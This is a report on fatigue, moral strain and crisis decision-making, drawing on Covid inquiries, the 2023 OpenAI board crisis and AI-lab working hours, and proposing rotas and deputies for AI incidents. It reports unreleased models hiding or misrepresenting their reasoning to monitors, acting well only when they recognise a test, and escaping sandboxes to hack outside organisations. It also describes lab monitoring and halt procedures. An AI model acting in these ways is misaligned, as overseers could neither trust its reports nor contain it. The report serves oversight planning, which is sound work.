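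All three conditions could arise when an AI company considers whether to resume training. The decision has no deadline, the company may need agreement from a regulator and a testing institute, and the three organisations may have different ideas of "safe enough". Similarly, intensive care doctors interviewed for *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue* said that when worn out by decisions, they tended to postpone non-urgent choices, but that emergencies were hardly affected.

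Delay alone does not prove decision inertia. The University of Liverpool's *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (2019) applies the idea to the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Fire officers took too long to replace the advice to stay indoors with an instruction to leave. But the public inquiry found that the fire service had not trained its commanders to recognise when such a building needed evacuating, so they may have been following a rule rather than agonising over two bad options.

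### What the pandemic surveys measured

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers for months had to make decisions with no good options, such as whether to let families visit dying patients. Health and public-health workers answered questions about their symptoms in several large surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Depression | Anxiety | PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, spring 2020 | 1,773 | 20.5% | 21.2% | 28.9%, including milder cases |
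| United States, spring 2021 | about 26,000 | 30.8% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| United States, March 2022 | 26,069 | 27.7% | 27.9% | 28.4% |
| China, during the epidemic | 3,809 | 26.0%, moderate or worse | 16.9%, moderate or worse | not given |

The Norwegian figures come from Johnson, Ebrahimi and Hoffart (2020), in *PTSD symptoms among health workers and public service providers*. The American figures come from Bryant-Genevier, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Symptoms of Depression, Anxiety, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidal Ideation*, and Koné, Horter and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation*. The 2021 depression rate was originally reported as 32.0%, but *Correction and Republication* (2021) explains that the researchers had wrongly scored 420 incomplete responses.

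Koné and colleagues surveyed a convenience sample, meaning whoever chose to answer. Distressed people may be more eager than others to respond, or too exhausted to do so. The lower rates in 2022 could mean workers were recovering, or that the most distressed had left their jobs.

The results also depend on how severe symptoms must be to count as a case. *Association between work stress and mental health in Chinese public health workers* found at least moderate depression in 26% of respondents, or 67% if mild cases are included. Questionnaires can also give much higher rates of illness than clinicians' assessments. In a 2023 report, Hannah Scott and colleagues described interviewing some of the English health workers who had filled in questionnaires. The questionnaires suggested that 53% had a common mental disorder such as depression or anxiety and 25% had PTSD, while the interviews suggested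 about 22% and 8%.

The rates in the table do not show how much of the distress was moral. Fradley, Sirois and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing moral injury in health care workers living in secular societies*, considered existing measures of moral injury unsuitable for countries such as Britain. They designed a ten-question scale and tested it on 858 health workers in autumn 2020. The surveys give good reason to expect widespread distress in a long AI crisis, but they cannot predict how many executives or officials would suffer a moral injury.

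### Advisers without a day off

The public inquiry into Britain's response to COVID-19 provides better evidence about senior people. In November 2025 its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported on decision-making in the four governments of the United Kingdom. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) found that the burden of advising ministers had fallen on a few people. Ian Young, the chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department, had a part-time post and no deputy. He worked seven days a week with almost no leave for a very long time. Frank Atherton, the chief medical officer for Wales, received emails and calls from many sources with requests, and lacked the staff to take full notes of early meetings.

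More than 350 scientists contributed to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times in two years. Most were unpaid and still had university jobs. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of England's deputy chief medical officers, recalled working about 16 hours a day at the beginning. Graham Medley, who worked on modelling the epidemic, said his colleagues had coped by working longer, "potentially with a consequent loss in performance and personal toll". His remark, though tentative, is one of the few in the report that connect overwork with the quality of advice.

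Advisers also faced threats. Two men assaulted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a London park, and he needed police protection for nine months. People threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family, and police asked them in the middle of the night to leave home for a few days. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government without pay, received death threats and told the inquiry she did not know whether she would serve on an advisory group again.

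The inquiry heard that publishing SAGE's advice and minutes had increased the abuse, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Hallett still recommended that governments publish technical advice early, and that they give advisers counselling and help with security. Her view seems reasonable, because outside experts would have found it harder to correct secret advice.

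### A prime minister who kept changing his mind

Many witnesses told the inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, avoided hard choices and reversed decisions. On the morning of 18 September 2020, Simon Case, the head of the civil service, said that Johnson was increasingly inclined towards a short national lockdown. By the end of the day, Johnson preferred tougher local measures. He announced a second lockdown in England on 31 October, six weeks after advisers first recommended new restrictions.

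In an epidemic, delay can make a difficult choice worse. If infections double every d days, waiting t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). With an illustrative doubling time of three weeks, a six-week delay would multiply them by 2^(42/21) = 4, though other restrictions may slow the growth.

The delay looks like decision inertia, and conditions in government resembled those in the disaster exercise. The health department pressed for restrictions and the Treasury for reopening. The government had not said how many infections it would tolerate. Angela McLean, a senior scientific adviser, called the aim of stopping infections from growing "only half a strategy".

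But the delay may have other explanations. Hallett thought it understandable that Johnson had wrestled with such profound decisions early on, but criticised him for still wavering once officials knew much more about the virus. Witnesses also said he told different people different things and responded to pressure from the press. Some believed he encouraged conflict because he thought it helped him decide. None of this shows that guilt or moral conflict caused the delay.

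Working relations at the centre of government were bad. An internal review in May 2020 found hostility between the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work, as well as poor leadership. Case said that "good people were just being smashed to pieces". Senior men talked over junior women or ignored them, and the centre struggled to recruit senior leaders. Hallett concluded that this culture had made both advice and decisions worse. Johnson denied that it had made "the slightest difference", and said he preferred an office that argued to one that quietly agreed with him.

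Wales allows a rough comparison. Hallett found no problems with leadership or culture there. The whole cabinet took part, and the first minister had to settle only two decisions himself. Wales also began a short lockdown in October, before England's. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of all four governments as often "too little, too late". A bad culture therefore cannot explain the slow start, though it may have made later delays worse.

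### Did moral strain make the decisions worse?

There is stronger evidence that the crisis harmed the people in charge than that moral strain harmed their decisions. Advisers described their own exhaustion and fear, and the police took the threats seriously. To link moral strain to a particular decision, researchers would need to know how troubled a person was at the time and how that person, or someone similar, decided when less troubled. An inquiry that relies on documents and later testimony cannot provide that information.

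The disaster exercise gives more direct evidence because researchers recorded behaviour as it happened, but it links delay to deadlines, agencies and goals rather than to measured guilt or distress. Moral discomfort might improve some decisions. A chief executive who feels uneasy about keeping quiet may ask for another opinion and disclose a danger sooner. An organisation that tried to remove all such discomfort could lose a useful warning.

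### What organisations tried

In March 2020 Neil Greenberg, the psychiatrist who had led the naval trial of TRiM, and his colleagues advised hospitals to tell staff frankly which moral dilemmas they were likely to face. The advice is sensible, since false reassurance may later feel like a betrayal, but there is little evidence that such briefings help. A 2008 study of British sailors and marines found no sign that a stress briefing given before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had improved their mental health. The researchers did not assign people to the briefing at random, and it covered stress in general rather than moral dilemmas.

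Some evidence supports training in ethics. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported in 2011 on an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders used film clips to discuss the treatment of civilians. The share of soldiers who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%, and the share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 14% to 5%. The study relied on soldiers' own answers and had no comparison group. Still, such training could prevent some moral injuries by preventing the wrongdoing that causes them.

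Hospitals can also call in ethics advisers. In a trial published in 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues randomly assigned 551 intensive care patients whose treatment was in dispute to receive an ethics consultation or usual care. Consultations did not change how many patients died, but patients who died spent less time in intensive care if they had received one. Most of the doctors, nurses and families found the consultations helpful. The trial is good evidence that outside advice can help settle a dispute, though it did not test whether consultations reduced moral injury among staff.

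Governments can also agree on how to weigh harms before the next decision is due. In April 2020 the Scottish government listed four kinds of harm: direct harm from the virus, and harm to other health care, society and the economy. Wales named indicators that would prompt ministers to consider new restrictions, and these informed its October lockdown. The Welsh method addresses two of the conditions linked to inertia by clarifying the goal and, in effect, creating a deadline. Hallett found the Scottish framework helpful but thought the government could have analysed the other harms better while giving priority to the virus. We don't know how either government would have decided without its framework.

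Sharing responsibility may make a painful choice easier to live with. Simona Botti and colleagues compared American and French parents whose newborns had died after life support was withdrawn. The American parents, who had usually made the decision themselves, reported more negative feelings than the French parents, whose doctors had usually made it. The groups were small, and the countries differ in other ways.

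Hallett believed that Johnson might have found decisions easier, and acted earlier, if he had involved his cabinet properly. But the disaster exercise shows that having more participants can also delay decisions. Several witnesses told the inquiry that the Welsh cabinet could decide quickly because relatively few people attended it.

Johnson became seriously ill in April 2020, and Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, stood in for him without written guidance. Hallett attributed the continuity of decision-making to good fortune, since the government had already made the most urgent decisions. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) accepted her call for formal cover but said only that the prime minister would make suitable arrangements. It gave more detail about the scientific advisers on SAGE, who already have access to wellbeing services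 and security advice. Officials will review the advisers' terms by 2027, including when to compensate their employers.

The best evidence for having supervisors check on staff comes from a trial in an Australian fire service. Josie Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned managers to either a waiting list or four hours of mental health training, which covered how to talk to someone who might be unwell. Six months later, work-related sick leave had fallen from 1.56% to 1.28% of working time among the trained managers' staff and risen from 0.95% to 1.23% among the untrained managers' staff. Some of this may be chance, because the trained managers' staff started with more sick leave, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The trial did not measure moral injury or the quality of decisions. A prime minister or chief executive has no supervisor in the usual sense, so a trusted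 colleague or board member would have to check on them instead.

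## Working conditions inside AI organisations, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, published an essay on how safety researchers should prepare for "final crunch time". He meant the last few months or years before extremely powerful AI arrives, when a few hundred people might do much of the work that decides whether it is safe. Most of his advice concerned skills, tools and access to the newest models, but he also asked researchers to find out in advance how much rest they needed.

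Tyre thought ambitious people often work past the point where another hour does more harm than good. Even those who know this may grudgingly rest only enough to keep functioning, even though more rest would let them achieve more in total. He suggested that people try different amounts of rest while there was still time and keep to the amount that produced the most good work.

Factory records support his basic claim. In 2014 the economist John Pencavel re-examined data on British munitions workers in the First World War and found that they produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one. Research is very different from making shells, which can be counted. Tyre's researchers would have to judge their own output, and the volunteers who slept six hours a night for two weeks judged theirs poorly. The right amount of rest may also differ between a calm month and a frightening one.

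Tyre also worried that fear might lead people who believed the future depended on them to deceive themselves about the danger, become frantic or sink into depression. He wanted them to stay steady enough to make hard decisions, but he did not know how anyone could learn this and offered meditation only as a guess. One reader replied that colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, had discussed but never held a drill in which they would spend up to a week pretending that a breakthrough had just happened.

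### Keeping up with AI systems

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gave a more specific reason for overwork. By June 2027 in the story, AI systems do most of the research at the leading company, and its human researchers wake each morning to another week's progress by the systems. The researchers work increasingly long hours, in shifts around the clock, and burn out because they believe these are the last months in which their work will matter.

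Longer hours would not help researchers much. A researcher who works twelve hours a day instead of eight can read 50% more results, but the AI systems produce several times as many, so the backlog in the queue described earlier would keep growing. Somebody would have to choose which results people could safely leave unread, and being rested would help them make that choice more than working four extra hours.

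Output per person has risen sharply. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, Digital Trends reports, and the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May. Anthropic cautions that the amount of code exaggerates the gain in productivity. Its engineers are still responsible for all that code, even if they leave much of the checking to software.

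### Five days at OpenAI

The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 is the best-known case of a few people making hurried decisions at a leading AI company. Four of the board's six members removed him on a video call on Friday the 17th. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said on a podcast that they had told almost nobody but their lawyers in advance, because they expected Altman to work against them if he found out.

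The directors put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. By Sunday night they had replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, who wrote that he had considered the job for only a few hours before accepting. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed their letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

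OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. According to the company's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified in a lawsuit in 2025 that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so no outside deadline had forced the decision that Friday.

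There is little evidence that exhaustion caused the reversals. Shear described his time in charge as "~72 very intense hours of work", but that doesn't show how well he made decisions. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had drifted through the following month feeling very low, but the decisions had already been made. The directors dismissed Altman before the hectic weekend began. They changed course after learning that nearly the whole staff might leave, which would be a good reason for a rested board to reconsider too.

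Secrecy and lack of preparation explain more. The directors consulted so few people that they missed the chance to hear that the staff would revolt. The chief executive then changed three times in five days. If a model had escaped from a test environment that Sunday, engineers might not have known whose permission they needed to shut it down.

### How long people say they work

Reports of extreme hours appeared well before the AI incidents of 2026. In August 2025, Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of more than 80 hours, weekends included, were becoming normal at AI startups. That October, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI companies regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Several of the researchers compared their situation to war.

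Many of the people the newspaper interviewed said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. They also said repeatedly that they worked these hours by choice, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said she did not want to leave good ideas unexplored in a race against time. People who choose to stay late lose as much sleep as those ordered to, and may be harder to send home.

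In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours most weeks, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said big development pushes could last weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. The former OpenAI employee also described regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment.

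These figures come from interviews, not rotas, time diaries or sleep monitors. Journalists look for striking cases, and people with moderate hours have less reason to talk to them. People also tend to overstate how long they work. John Robinson and his colleagues compared such estimates with time diaries and found the largest errors among those who claimed the longest weeks. A reported 80-hour week may include dinners at the office or messages answered at home.

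If the figures are roughly right, though, they leave little time for sleep. A week has 168 hours, so a person who works W hours a week and sleeps s hours a night has (168 − W)/7 − s hours a day for everything else, including meals, washing and travel.

| Hours worked per week | Left each day after 8 hours' sleep | Left each day after 6 hours' sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 80 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
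| 90 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Someone who works 70 hours a week can still get a full night's sleep. At 100 hours, sleeping eight hours a night leaves less than two hours a day for everything else, and most people would probably cut their sleep first. The range the Wall Street Journal reported starts at 80 hours, the weekly limit for American trainee doctors.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding tool Codex, described his working hours in a 2025 essay about his year at the company. The team wrote and released Codex in seven weeks. Most nights he worked until eleven or midnight, then woke at 5:30 with a newborn and was back in the office at seven. The night before the release, he and four colleagues stayed up until four in the morning to get the software running, then returned at eight for the announcement.

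French-Owen's timetable allowed at most about six and a half hours of sleep, close to that of the six-hour group in the laboratory, and it lasted more than three times as long as the experiment. The baby accounts for some of the lost sleep. He was proud of the work and wrote warmly about the company, and nothing in his essay suggests that the team made a dangerous mistake. But this was an ordinary product release, and if a serious incident had begun the next day, the people who knew the system best would already have been short of sleep.

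Commercial emergencies can have the same effect. When Google's models overtook OpenAI's on several tests in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, with daily calls and temporary transfers between teams, according to *AI Roundup 147*. Meta workers told the BBC that managers had "drafted" them onto AI projects at short notice, and one former employee said the only way to refuse was to resign. Meta has reportedly softened this practice.

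In the summer of 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI was largely closing for a week so that staff, many of whom had been working 80 hours a week, could recover. Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time, and one of OpenAI's leaders warned staff that Meta might use the break to press them into quick decisions. The executives planned to keep working, so the week off did little for the people whose judgment the company would most need in a crisis.

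### When AI tools add work

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a technology company with about 200 employees. They watched people at work, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. Digital Trends reports that employees who used generative AI worked faster but also took on more, and that work spread into their breaks, often without any request from a manager.

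The researchers explained how this happened in a February 2026 article. AI made unfamiliar tasks seem manageable, so designers and product managers began writing code, which engineers then had to check and correct. People sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. They also kept several tasks running at once, so they switched attention more often and had more results to check.

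For someone in charge during a crisis, losing small breaks could matter more than having extra tasks. An executive who once had to wait until morning for an analysis can now get one at midnight, read it and ask for another. Each request takes a minute, but together they fill the breaks when the executive might have eaten, slept or noticed that they were asking the wrong question.

Ranganathan and Ye studied one company and had no comparison group without AI, so a growing business or a new manager could account for part of the change. Their research was also still in progress when they described it. Because the company did not require anyone to use AI, the enthusiasm of its keenest users matters more, and the result is harder to apply to workplaces where use is compulsory. The researchers did not test whether people's decisions got worse.

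In its policy paper on the "intelligence age", OpenAI suggests using such gains differently, with incentives for trials of a 32-hour or four-day week where AI cuts routine work. The former employee who spoke to the BBC said the company had not tried a four-day week while they were there.

### Stress leave at the testing institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, would be central to any AI crisis. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of its staff had gone on sick leave because of stress. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of the report, attributes low morale and burnout there to the demanding schedule of testing unreleased models and to fears about how fast AI was advancing. A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you are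 working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

Babel's *Співробітники провідних ШІ-компаній звільняються та йдуть на лікарняні* cites a former employee who said that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially alarmed by the latest jump in capabilities. They had to test for dangers such as a model's ability to help create viruses unlike any in nature. The few people who understand a particular danger may also be the most distressed by it, and the hardest to replace while they are ill.

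The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no rate of stress leave to compare with other workplaces. The institute had roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so if "several" meant five, about one in twenty had taken stress leave. That would be a serious loss for a team of specialists, but it would not show that most staff were unwell.

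The pace of testing is better documented. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. The tests may have started before the announcement, so they may have taken longer than six days. Still, the companies decide when to finish a model, so the institute's staff cannot spread the work evenly over the year.

The institute's duties grew again on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people could control it. He cited a letter from the institute saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The government also said the institute would publish details of new international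 standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Unless the institute's staff grows as quickly as its duties, the people who test models will also have to write standards and brief ministers.

### Burnout and protest

Some people have left AI companies because they were worn out, and others because they objected to what their employers were doing. Hieu Pham, a researcher who had worked at xAI and then spent over seven months at OpenAI, left mainly for the first reason. Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’* reports that when he left OpenAI, he wrote that he was burnt out and that the decline in mental health he "used to scoff at" was real and dangerous. He was proud of his work and praised his colleagues. But he had also written in February 2026 that he finally felt "the existential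 threat that AI is posing". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted this alongside news of two other departures that week.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 for a different reason. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Fortune (2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but could not get out of the race. His account of Anthropic describes something close to moral distress. A holiday would not have changed his view of either company, though it might have helped Pham.

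Public resignations cannot show how common either problem is, because most people leave quietly or stay. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs a psychology research organisation, described a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 59% reported burnout. Just over half said such problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder.

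With 80 respondents, chance alone could move the burnout figure by about 11 percentage points either way. Selection bias could move it further in either direction, as in the pandemic surveys. If burnt-out people were twice as likely as others to respond, a true rate of 42% would produce the reported 59%.

The survey also had no comparison group. Young academics report similar levels of anxiety and depression in other surveys, and much AI safety work resembles early academic life, with short contracts, repeated applications and strong competition for a few permanent posts. So the distress may come partly from insecure jobs and long hours, not only from fear of catastrophe. That would be fairly good news, because employers can offer longer contracts more easily than they can make AI safe. But the survey provides little information about chief executives and heads of safety, who have different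 worries.

### Staff who fear their own models

By November 2026, people inside the leading AI companies feared models that the companies had already built. Mills reported for Axios that more than two dozen sources had described an internal dispute over whether Anthropic and OpenAI could ever safely release their most powerful systems. Some people wanted to keep such models inside the companies, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Insiders also disagreed about whether researchers could fix the problem.

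According to these sources, some unreleased models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. If so, safety teams have to do more work and can be less certain of their conclusions. They can no longer take a model's written reasoning at face value, and whenever a model behaves well in a test, they have to consider whether it did so only because it recognised the test. A tired reviewer has an obvious reason to accept a reassuring result, since questioning it means working longer.

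Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The executives may disagree, and two dozen people who chose to speak to a reporter are not a representative sample of two companies. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even when this was costly. Both replies concerned the models and did not address how the staff were coping.

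Some employees may suffer moral injury if they come to believe they helped build something harmful and did not stop it. Distrust would cause a practical problem sooner. During an incident, a chief executive depends on engineers to report bad news quickly, but those who think the chief executive cares mainly about profit may go to a journalist instead, or say nothing.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

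KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six events at four companies, announced between 21 July and 28 September 2026. The first was OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The events averaged about one every two weeks but came in clusters. The accounts describe what the models did and include very little about the hours of the people who responded, so their workload has to be inferred from the tasks.

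Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. At one minute per run, one person would have needed 2,350 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Software surely did much of the reading, but people still had to decide what to search for, examine the suspicious cases and contact the victims. At Meta, the fault lay in a test that an outside firm, Irregular, had run, so Meta also had to find out what Irregular had done.

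Outsiders often determined when AI companies had to respond to incidents. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Later that month, the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. In the same week that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its investigators may therefore also have had to work out whether its agents were responsible.

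Pausing the training of a model can reduce some employees' work while adding to that of others. The engineers who keep the training running may no longer have to work at night, but the security and alignment teams, which have to fix whatever prompted the pause, may work harder than before. Managers also have to explain the delay to customers and investors, and decide when to resume training.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The start moved from November to January, and Amodei said the delay was a precaution, not a response to a specific incident, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). A delay that starts before an emergency is more likely to give people some rest, because nobody is trying to contain an intrusion at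 the same time. But the company intends to use the six weeks to improve security and alignment, so the teams responsible for that work may have a deadline to meet instead of time to rest.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can help develop its successors. The rule was meant to slow down AI development, but it may also protect reviewers' sleep, because for at least two weeks colleagues cannot ask them to approve that use by morning. Reviewers could still work late for all 14 days if too few of them share the testing.

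The training delay has no fixed end. Amodei said it could continue past January if Anthropic had not made enough progress on its safeguards. Someone at the company will therefore have to judge how much progress is enough, weeks after its stock market debut on 19 November and while new shareholders are waiting for the next model.

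## What AI decision-makers could prepare in advance, as of December 2026

Under Anthropic's published rules, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer are likely to judge in January whether the company has made enough progress to start training again. The officer is in charge of implementing the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 of that policy, in force since July 2026, gives the two of them the final say on risk assessments and on the development plans that depend on those assessments. Anthropic names no deputy for either post in the policy's governance rules, so an outsider could not tell from those rules who would decide if one of them were ill that week or had barely slept.

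### What the organisations have published

When OpenAI's monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams don't have to wake the chief executive first.

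This rule suits people who have just woken up. Someone paged at 4 a.m. may spend most of the half hour in sleep inertia, but they only have to recognise that they are unsure. A groggy engineer might still dismiss a real alarm, but a company could reduce that risk by requiring two people to agree that an alarm is false. The rule covers only the halt, so people still have to decide whom to tell and when to resume, and OpenAI does not name stand-ins for them.

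The first steps seem to have worked in September, when a model found a way onto the internet. The software flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also simulated the July escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and estimated that its improved software could have raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied, so a new kind of escape might take longer to detect. Even half that warning would give a small group time to halt the activity and then sleep in turns before deciding anything else.

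OpenAI also claims in its governance framework to have round-the-clock incident response, but the framework does not mention deputies, limits on hours or psychological support. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before each new stage, from training to internal use to public release. These reviews may also involve the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee, so more people have to be available and thinking clearly.

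Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate governance function" determines whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. The framework's one-paragraph governance section names no people or posts, and an outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of an internal review council. They could cover for each other if either has the authority to act alone.

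In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to develop internal safety procedures for incidents. The governance commitments in version 3.4 do not include that promise, though the company may well have such procedures. Anthropic has planned for a conflict of interest in one key post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff can report a policy breach to an executive who does not answer to that officer, and if the report concerns the officer's own conduct, the possible recipients must include a board member. The company could plan for the officer's absence in much the same way.

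The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so British employment law protects its staff. The law limits most employees to an average of 48 hours a week unless they agree in writing to work more, and normally gives them 11 hours' rest in every 24. But it exempts managers who control their own working time, and they may be the people most needed in a crisis. These rules don't show whether the institute has a night rota or a deputy for each specialist.

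The companies may have deputies and support for staff even though their safety frameworks don't describe any. Employers usually keep rotas and health benefits in internal documents, and publishing deputies' names would give attackers a list of targets. Outsiders cannot check whether the arrangements exist or would work.

### A rota for three roles

The invented case of the model that reached an outside server involved three key people: the chief executive, the head of safety and the engineer who leads training. To have somebody awake and on duty in each role at all times, a company must cover 168 hours a week per role. Two shifts a day, with a half-hour overlap at each change, add another 7 hours. If each person works h hours a week and is absent for a fraction a of the time, each role needs

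175 / (h × (1 − a)) people.

If people work a 48-hour week and are absent 10% of the time, each role needs 175/43.2, or about 4.05 people, for a total of 13. The number needed depends heavily on the length of the working week.

| Hours per person per week | People per role | Total for three roles |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.86 | 15 |
| 48 | 4.05 | 13 |
| 60 | 3.24 | 10 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 8 |

The 48-hour version needs a thirteenth person who can stand in for an executive, a safety specialist and an engineer, and hardly anyone could do all three jobs. It makes more sense to appoint four people to each role and have everyone work 48.6 hours a week. The 80-hour version needs far fewer people, but it would not protect their judgment and health, because each of them would work more than six 12.5-hour shifts a week, about half of them at night.

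Many organisations could not find even 12 suitable people. A smaller design uses six, the three usual decision-makers and one deputy for each. Two people can cover a role from seven in the morning to eleven at night, but not around the clock, because each would have to work 87.5 hours a week. Covering those 16 hours, with one half-hour overlap a day, takes 115.5 hours a week, or just under 58 hours each.

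At night, monitoring staff would stay on shift and could halt an activity on their own authority. One of the six would be on call for urgent questions the night staff could not settle, and the other five would turn off their phones. Non-urgent matters would wait until 7 a.m. Each person would be on call about one night in six, so if a call came one night in four, each would lose part of a night's sleep about once in 24 nights.

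This design leaves little room for absences. If each person is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the six will be missing on 47% of days (1 − 0.9⁶). Both people in a given role will be missing on 1% of days, so at least one of the three roles will have nobody available on about 3% of days. Real absences would cluster more, because colleagues catch the same infections and go through the same bad weeks. When one of a pair is away, the other faces 16-hour days alone, so the company should also agree in advance on which work to postpone.

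The larger rota provides a rested decision-maker at 4 a.m., which is worthwhile only if decisions at that hour cannot wait. The case for it is probably strongest for the engineer's role, since a technical failure can get worse by the hour, while few public statements have to go out overnight. A company could therefore have four lead engineers and two people in each of the other roles, eight in all. With either design, it needs to move other work away from these people, or shorter shifts could backfire, as they seem to have done in the ROSTERS trial.

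### What a deputy needs

A deputy needs written authority before the crisis starts. The document should specify which decisions it covers, when it takes effect, when it ends and whom the deputy must inform. Lawyers must then check it against the company's charter and contracts or, for an official, the law that grants the power. Dominic Raab had no such document when he stood in for Boris Johnson.

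Leaders will probably find it easier to delegate the power to halt training than the power to resume it, because a mistaken halt wastes time and money but a mistaken restart could do irreversible damage. A deputy might therefore be able to halt training alone but need a second signature to restart it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer should have different deputies, because otherwise one tired person could make a decision that normally takes two.

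Boards also need cover for directors who are unavailable. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Approval could stall while directors are travelling or asleep, or directors could approve a report they have only skimmed.

Access is easier to arrange but can be overlooked. The deputy needs working accounts, security clearance, keys to the right rooms and the phone numbers of people at the regulator and testing institute. Someone should test these every month, since passwords expire and people change jobs. The outside contacts also need to know the deputy, because an official called at midnight by a stranger may reasonably insist on speaking to the chief executive.

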